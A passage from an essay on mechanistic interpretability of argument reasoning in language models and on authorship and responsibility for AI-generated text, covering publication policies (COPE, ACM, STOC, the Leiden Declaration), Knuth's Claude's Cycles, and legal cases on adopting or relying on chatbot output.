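Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, extended this work to 11 logical rules and other models. The facts mattered most in the early layers, the logical formula in the middle ones and the question in the late ones, even when the formula came before the facts. But they analysed only problems where a model got both the original and an altered version right, so the results don't show how models fail. For one model, 35 per cent of the problems met that condition.

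In ordinary prose, writers mark support with connectives such as "so". Miao and Kan (2025), in *Discursive Circuits*, gave GPT-2, a model from 2019, the words "Bob is hungry" followed by either "so" or "but". The model had to choose between "he goes to the canteen" and "the canteen is closed". About 0.2 per cent of its connections were enough to reproduce most of its behaviour on such choices. The model did poorly on relations of reason and result, which matter most in arguments.

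*Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-like Models on Summarization Tasks* (Mishra, 2025) compared a small GPT-2 model before and after training on summaries of news articles. After training, 62 per cent of its attention heads concentrated on fewer words than before. One head now focused on the first sentences of paragraphs, a shortcut that requires no understanding. Mishra looked mainly at patterns of attention and didn't trace which patterns caused the summaries.

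None of these studies looked inside a model for the structure of an argument it was summarising. A study that did could use new arguments with the same form as Aunt Dahlia's, with a few irrelevant premises added. It would need to find an internal state that links the conclusion to the two premises it depends on and not to the others. That state should stay the same when the sentences are reordered, and change when "all" becomes "most".

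The researchers could then copy the state from the "most" version into the model as it summarised the "all" version. If the model now described the conclusion as only likely, it would have been using its representation of the support. If the summary stayed the same, the model might have had the information but not used it. A positive result would show something close to the map with adjustable parts that Grimm describes, though it wouldn't satisfy someone who thinks understanding has to be conscious.

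A similar experiment could explain Opus 4's mistake about the belief premise. Researchers would look for a state that marks a sentence as making a moral claim, check whether it was active for "Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline", and weaken it. If the model then rejected the bad critique, that state probably caused the mistake. Anthropic has not released the weights of Opus 4, so outsiders would have to try this on an open model that makes the same mistake.

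## Who may sign the text and who answers for it

A tutor who receives a model's summary of Nelson's paper can't look inside the model, and would usually rather question the student who sent it. If the summary has "most" where Nelson wrote "all", the tutor will want to know whether the student misread the paper or never opened it. A student who only passed on the model's sentence may have no answer.

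### Why readers want someone behind a text

In *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025), an essay on the forum LessWrong, TsviBT argues that people shouldn't share a model's text as though someone had written it. TsviBT imagines two people who think in quite different ways but publish identical texts. TsviBT thinks the difference matters to readers, even though they see only the words, because how to interpret a text, and how to deal with whoever published it, depends on how it came about.

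When people assert something, they stake some of their reputation on it. Others remember who turned out to be right, and on what subjects, so they may trust one friend about mathematics and another about handling emotions. They can also ask the speaker for definitions, examples and remaining doubts, and trace the claim to its source. Suppose David wants to shun Alice because Carol calls her a liar and Bob calls her a cheat. If Carol and Bob are both relying on Eve, David has only one witness. A model's text is hard to trace because it mostly repeats, without sources, what people generally say. Two students who had consulted the same model about Nelson could easily be mistaken for two independent readers of the paper.

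TsviBT also doubts that there is ever a good reason to post such text, and would rather see the prompt. People who haven't investigated the text's surprising claims don't know whether they are true, and people who have could write something better. If nothing in the text is surprising, there seems to be no reason to post it.

The essay's boldest claim is that a model's sentence is "said by no one, to no one, for no reason". Several readers objected that models have something like thoughts, but the argument doesn't depend on whether they do. As one commenter put it, even if models had minds, their text would not be the testimony of the person who posted it. Another pointed out that nearly the same is true of a human ghostwriter's text, but ghostwriters were too expensive for this to be much of a problem.

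Reynolds makes a more limited claim, that a model inherits the products of testimony without its standing. Its training text contains many reports that people made and corrected, and those corrections can still affect what it writes. But ordinary testimony also involves a speaker who takes responsibility and a hearer who trusts the speaker under shared norms, and a model's answer comes with neither. Reynolds also expects training to preserve general patterns better than particulars, so a model would be especially prone to inventing quotations, identifiers and lists of authors, which readers need to trace a claim.

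### What a person adds by adopting a text

Some texts are useful without anyone vouching for them. One reply to TsviBT compares a 2,000-digit number that refutes a famous conjecture with a collection of Vietnam veterans' accounts of human rights abuses. Anyone can check the number, so it is just as valuable if a model produced it, but the accounts would be worthless if a model had written them. A summary falls in between, because a reader who has the paper can check it, but people often read summaries to avoid reading the paper.

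The most important reply is that a person who checks and adopts a model's text can answer for it. Suppose someone shares a summary with the caption, "I asked a model to summarise this document. I've reviewed the result closely and I think it's very good." The caption is that person's testimony about the summary. Readers now have somebody to question, whose reputation will suffer if the summary is wrong.

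TsviBT concedes that the objection weakens as a person changes more of the text. But the amount of change seems a poor measure, because an editor who checks ten sentences and finds them all correct has no reason to change them. The test should be whether the editor would have changed a wrong sentence.

Someone can check a text without being able to write a better one, because writing readable prose is a separate skill. A logician with poor English, for example, may be very good at spotting a mistake in an English summary. The prompt isn't always a good substitute for the text, because the text may have come out of a long conversation in which the person made many corrections.

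Adopting a model's text only means presenting it as one's own, which a careless person can do with one click. To give readers the kind of testimony TsviBT wants, the person must also have read and understood the text and be ready to defend it.

Reading a summary has to include comparing it with the source, since nobody can spot an error such as a wrong "most" from the summary alone. The comparison has to cover everything the person vouches for. Reynolds notes that a user who checks a claim makes it possible to correct that claim, but this doesn't help correct the claims nobody checked.

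How much a person needs to understand depends on what the text asserts. Pigden could adopt a summary that begins "Nelson argues" but not one that begins "Nelson shows". With either verb, someone who doesn't see why "all" matters can't tell a harmless rewording from one that ruins the argument.

Being ready to defend a text means answering questions about it and withdrawing what turns out to be wrong. A student can reasonably use a model to find a page number, but if the student pastes each of the tutor's questions into a chatbot and sends back the replies, the tutor is still questioning the chatbot. TsviBT also objects to people who post a model's claims and, when the claims prove false, say it was only generated text. They should accept the blame if they would have taken credit for a correct claim.

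Reynolds's own paper contains a declaration of this kind. It names the models that helped with drafting and editing, and Reynolds takes responsibility for the claims, arguments and errors. *ACM's New AI Policy Is Almost Right* (2026) is a blog post by a general co-chair of a 2027 conference on recommender systems. An AI wrote most of it from a detailed prompt and a set of research papers. The co-chair takes full responsibility for the post, calls it entirely his or her own opinion, and estimates that the whole job took about an hour instead of a day or more. Readers therefore know who is responsible for any mistakes, but they can't tell how much of that hour went on checking the post's many statistics.

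The machine-learning conference NeurIPS faced the same difficulty in 2026 with position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting experiments. The organisers accepted that an author could use AI responsibly by verifying every line and letting it only rephrase human ideas. But a reader of an obviously generated paper can't know whether the author did so, and the organisers decided they couldn't rely on authors' declarations because so many submissions seemed to break the rules. They required position papers to be substantially human-written, a rule that will also exclude some authors who checked everything.

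### Signing without a sense of ownership

People often sign a model's text without feeling that it is theirs. In *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (2024), Draxler, Werner and colleagues reported two studies, with 30 and 96 participants, in which people used a model to produce short personal texts. The participants didn't see themselves as the texts' owners or authors, but they tended not to name the AI as an author in public. Matching the text to a participant's own style didn't change their sense of ownership, but having more influence over the text increased it. When participants believed a ghostwriter was human, they were more likely to regard the text as the ghostwriter's.

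People can be committed to a text without feeling that it is theirs. A minister who reads out a speechwriter's text is bound by it even if she feels nothing for its phrases. But if the feeling of ownership depends on how much influence a person had, lacking it may be a useful warning. Someone who doesn't feel that an essay is theirs should probably check that they can defend it before signing. A short personal message makes few claims that anyone would challenge, so these studies don't show whether people would sign a philosophical argument as readily.

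### The rule that authors must answer for their work

Most academic publishers follow the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which holds that AI tools can't be authors because they can't take responsibility for the work. They also aren't legal entities, so they can't declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright. According to a guide from Oklahoma State University, COPE's statement dates from February 2023 and also makes authors fully responsible for their manuscripts, including any parts that an AI tool produced.

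The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society that publishes many of the main journals and conference papers in computing, has a more detailed rule. Every author must be an identifiable human being, have made a substantial intellectual contribution and take full responsibility for the published work (ACM, 2023). A student who carefully checks an essay that a model wrote from a one-line prompt can take responsibility for it, but has contributed hardly any of its ideas. Adopting a text is therefore not enough to make someone its author under ACM's rule.

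In 2023 ACM also required authors to disclose that a model had generated text, but it has since dropped this requirement. SIGCSE TS's *Policies on Generative AI, LLMs, and Related Tools*, the rules of a conference on computing education, quote ACM's new policy. Authors must describe any AI they used in the research itself, but needn't mention help with writing. They answer for problematic content whatever its source, and ACM may reject or retract the whole paper. *ACM's New AI Policy Is Almost Right* defends the change, arguing that a note such as "We used ChatGPT to improve the writing" is nearly useless because the model may have removed a few typos or rewritten every sentence.

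Other organisers still want disclosure. Jacobs, Gama and colleagues (2026), in *Preparing for FAccT 2027*, announced that a conference on fairness and accountability in computing would lift its ban on generated text, provided that authors disclose substantive uses and remain fully responsible. Disclosure seems especially worthwhile in philosophy, where writing and research are hard to separate. If a model changes "may follow" to "follows" to improve the writing, it also changes the thesis.

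*Responsibility is not required for authorship* (2025), an article in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, challenges COPE's reasoning. It accepts that an AI can't be answerable for a paper but argues that an author doesn't have to be. Existing practice gives this view some support. ACM allows authors who die before publication to stay on the paper if their family or estate agrees, even though they can't answer questions about it. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow (2026), in *Authorship in the AI Age*, mentions the paper that verified the Higgs boson, which lists nearly three thousand authors. Presumably few of them could defend the whole paper.

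In both cases, however, somebody alive can answer for the work. That suggests a weaker rule, under which every paper needs at least one author who can answer for it, and the others, including a model, need only have contributed. The main objection is that a model would then share the credit for a paper but never the blame. The physicists and the dead author at least had something to lose when they put their names to the work. Philosophers of assertion, in their debate about sanctions, also disagree about whether a model has anything to lose.

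### The Leiden Declaration and OpenAI's reply

The rules came under pressure in 2026, when models began to prove theorems that mathematicians had long failed to prove. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) appeared on 2 June, after a conference in Leiden in September 2025. The International Mathematical Union endorsed it, and more than 2,600 people have signed. Under the heading "Affirm the humanity of authorship", the signatories hold that credit and responsibility should go to humans, not automated systems. In their view, AI may obscure the collective human labour behind a result but doesn't replace it. Human authors alone answer for a proof's correctness and its references to earlier work, and they should disclose the tools they used.

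OpenAI took a different view in August, when it published proofs from an unreleased model. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the problems had gone at least ten years without progress on the main result, and solving them would have taken about $2,000 of computation at the company's usual prices. People then prepared the manuscripts with the same model. OpenAI expressed respect for the declaration's signatories, but held that claiming human authorship of a proof generated entirely by an AI would misrepresent what the system did and what human intellectual work is. The company took responsibility for the correctness of the proofs.

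The two sides disagree less than it seems, because readers use an author's name on a paper both to identify who answers for the work and to infer who thought of it. OpenAI is right that a human name with no explanation would mislead readers about who or what found the proof. But the declaration also asks for disclosure, so a paper that follows it would mislead nobody, since it would carry a human name and a statement that a model found the argument. In Goffman's terms, the human would be the principal, and readers would know from the statement that the model was largely the author.

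They do disagree about credit. The Leiden signatories think much of it belongs to the mathematicians whose published work the models learned from, often without citing it. Fortnow wouldn't list those mathematicians as authors even if it were possible, since researchers normally cite the work they rely on. Citation works only if someone finds out what the model relied on, so the declaration asks authors to make an active effort to find out. Bachman, in *The Leiden Declaration*, replies that faster progress may be worth the loss of individual credit. Perhaps it is, but someone still needs to answer for mistakes.

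Michael Harris, a mathematician in the group that drafted the declaration, responded to OpenAI in *Quick clarification on authorship*. Harris describes the declaration's position as a political statement, which nobody could deduce from a universal concept of authorship. That seems right, so facts about how a model found a proof can't refute the position. Harris also quotes a colleague who calls it clever of OpenAI's staff to "take all responsibility and no credit". The company gives up little by doing this, since crediting the model advertises its product.

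Harris ran OpenAI's statement through a program that tries to detect AI-generated text. The program classified the sentence about misrepresenting human authorship as AI-written and the rest as human-written. Harris doesn't vouch for the program's reliability, and the result may well be wrong. Even if a model did write the sentence, it would still commit OpenAI, because OpenAI published it as its own view.

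### Human ideas and machine ideas

When a model writes up a person's ideas, the person can more easily check the result because they know what they meant, but fluent wording may shift the meaning without their noticing. If the person instead writes up a model's idea, the wording is less of a concern, but they have to understand something they didn't think of.

In February 2026, Donald Knuth, who wrote *The Art of Computer Programming*, credited a language model in a paper without listing it as an author. He had spent several weeks on a problem about dividing the one-way links of certain networks into routes that each visit every point once, and then learned that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved it. *Claude's Cycles* (Knuth, 2026) reports this in its opening sentences and also credits the model in its title, but it lists only Knuth as author.

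Claude earned its place in the title of Knuth's *Claude's Cycles*. Schiele (2026), in *Don Knuth names his latest work after Claude.ai*, explains that Claude found the construction in about an hour, with restarts after errors and repeated reminders to document its progress. Knuth then wrote the formal proof and generalised the result, finding exactly 760 "Claude-like" solutions. This work is good evidence that he understands the construction, so readers can take their questions to him. *Claude's Cycles* satisfies the Leiden signatories' demand for a responsible human and OpenAI's demand for honesty about where the idea came from.

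The mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), describes a five-page paper that Anthropic posted on 2 December 2026. The paper is signed by Claude, so nobody took on Knuth's role by name. The problem is whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional Hilbert space maps some closed subspace, other than zero and the whole space, into itself. The paper proves that the answer is no by constructing a counterexample. An internal model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

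Claude's signature accurately shows where the argument came from, and there is little reason to doubt the proof. But a journal that follows COPE couldn't publish the paper with that signature. Readers also can't question the model that found the argument, because it is internal to Anthropic. A public version of Claude might explain the proof very well, but it would be explaining another model's work. In practice, a reader who found a mistake would write to Anthropic.

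OpenAI's paper on the Erdős unit distance problem, a question in geometry, lists only "OpenAI" as author. Fortnow reports that an OpenAI researcher defended this on the grounds that the whole company had contributed. ACM doesn't accept collective authors. A company can commit itself to a claim, but readers still need to know which person to ask about the proof. Fortnow suggests listing everyone who worked on the model, with at least one named contact. He considers a released model a tool, so outsiders who prove something with it needn't list its developers and need only disclose what it did.

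Fortnow also imagines writing a paper with a student by email, with both apparently doing equal work, and then learning that the student was mostly feeding the emails to ChatGPT and sending back its replies. Fortnow would take the student off the paper, but finds it strange to publish it under a single name. Both reactions make sense, because the student contributed almost nothing and only pretended to adopt the replies, while the remaining author can answer for the paper but didn't think of all of it. A single name with a clear statement about ChatGPT would be accurate, as it was for Knuth.

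A person who checks a text becomes answerable for it but does not become its source. Suppose the student had instead checked every reply and could defend it. The student would have done real work, and the professor would have had someone to argue with. But the professor would still have been wrong about whose ideas the replies contained, and might have praised the student highly for them in a reference.

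### Why STOC asks for a video

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, now asks authors for evidence that they understand their papers. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says that people can use AI to solve important open problems without understanding them or why anyone cares about them. Such authors could hardly explain their results to an audience, and the conference exists partly so that researchers can learn from one another's talks.

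STOC's organisers also worried about receiving too many papers. The 2025 and 2026 conferences each received about 800 submissions, and they expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027. The public list shows 1,665, even with a limit of five per author. STOC's call for papers requires all authors to be human and take full responsibility. Submissions carry the authors' names, partly because the organisers think authors should be willing to stand behind their work.

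Each STOC paper needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which at least one author appears on screen and explains the main ideas. The *Author Video Instructions* allow AI to help with the slides and editing, but a human author must give the talk. Reviewers don't have to watch it, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor. The organisers say the decision still depends mainly on the paper.

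A video is better evidence of understanding than a signature, because it is hard to talk for half an hour about a proof one doesn't follow. It is weaker evidence than a conversation, because an author could rehearse a script that a model wrote, and nobody can interrupt to ask what happens if an assumption changes. Ten minutes of live questions would test understanding better, but someone would have to arrange them for 1,665 papers. Even watching every video once would take about 700 hours, or seven for each of the 99 committee members. Authors will hear the decisions on 1 February 2027, so it is too early to know how well the experiment has worked.

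### Adopted text in court

Courts had rules about adopting other people's words long before language models. Hearsay is, roughly, a statement made outside court and offered as proof of what it says, and American courts often exclude it. But under the Federal Rules of Evidence, one side may use a statement against an opponent who has shown that they adopted it or believed it to be true. Suppose a company director emails colleagues a model's summary of a safety report and adds, "This is exactly right." If the summary says that the brakes were faulty, an injured driver's lawyer could argue that the director adopted that claim. Forwarding the summary without comment would be a weaker sign of adoption.

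Lawyers answer for what they sign even if they haven't read it properly. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, one lawyer used ChatGPT for research, and a colleague signed the resulting brief without checking the decisions it cited, several of which didn't exist. The judge saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool, but fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, partly because they had stood by the invented decisions after others questioned them.

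A company may have to answer for text that none of its staff has seen. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about refunds on bereavement fares. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal rejected this because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. The tribunal didn't need to decide whether the chatbot had asserted anything or understood the refund policy.
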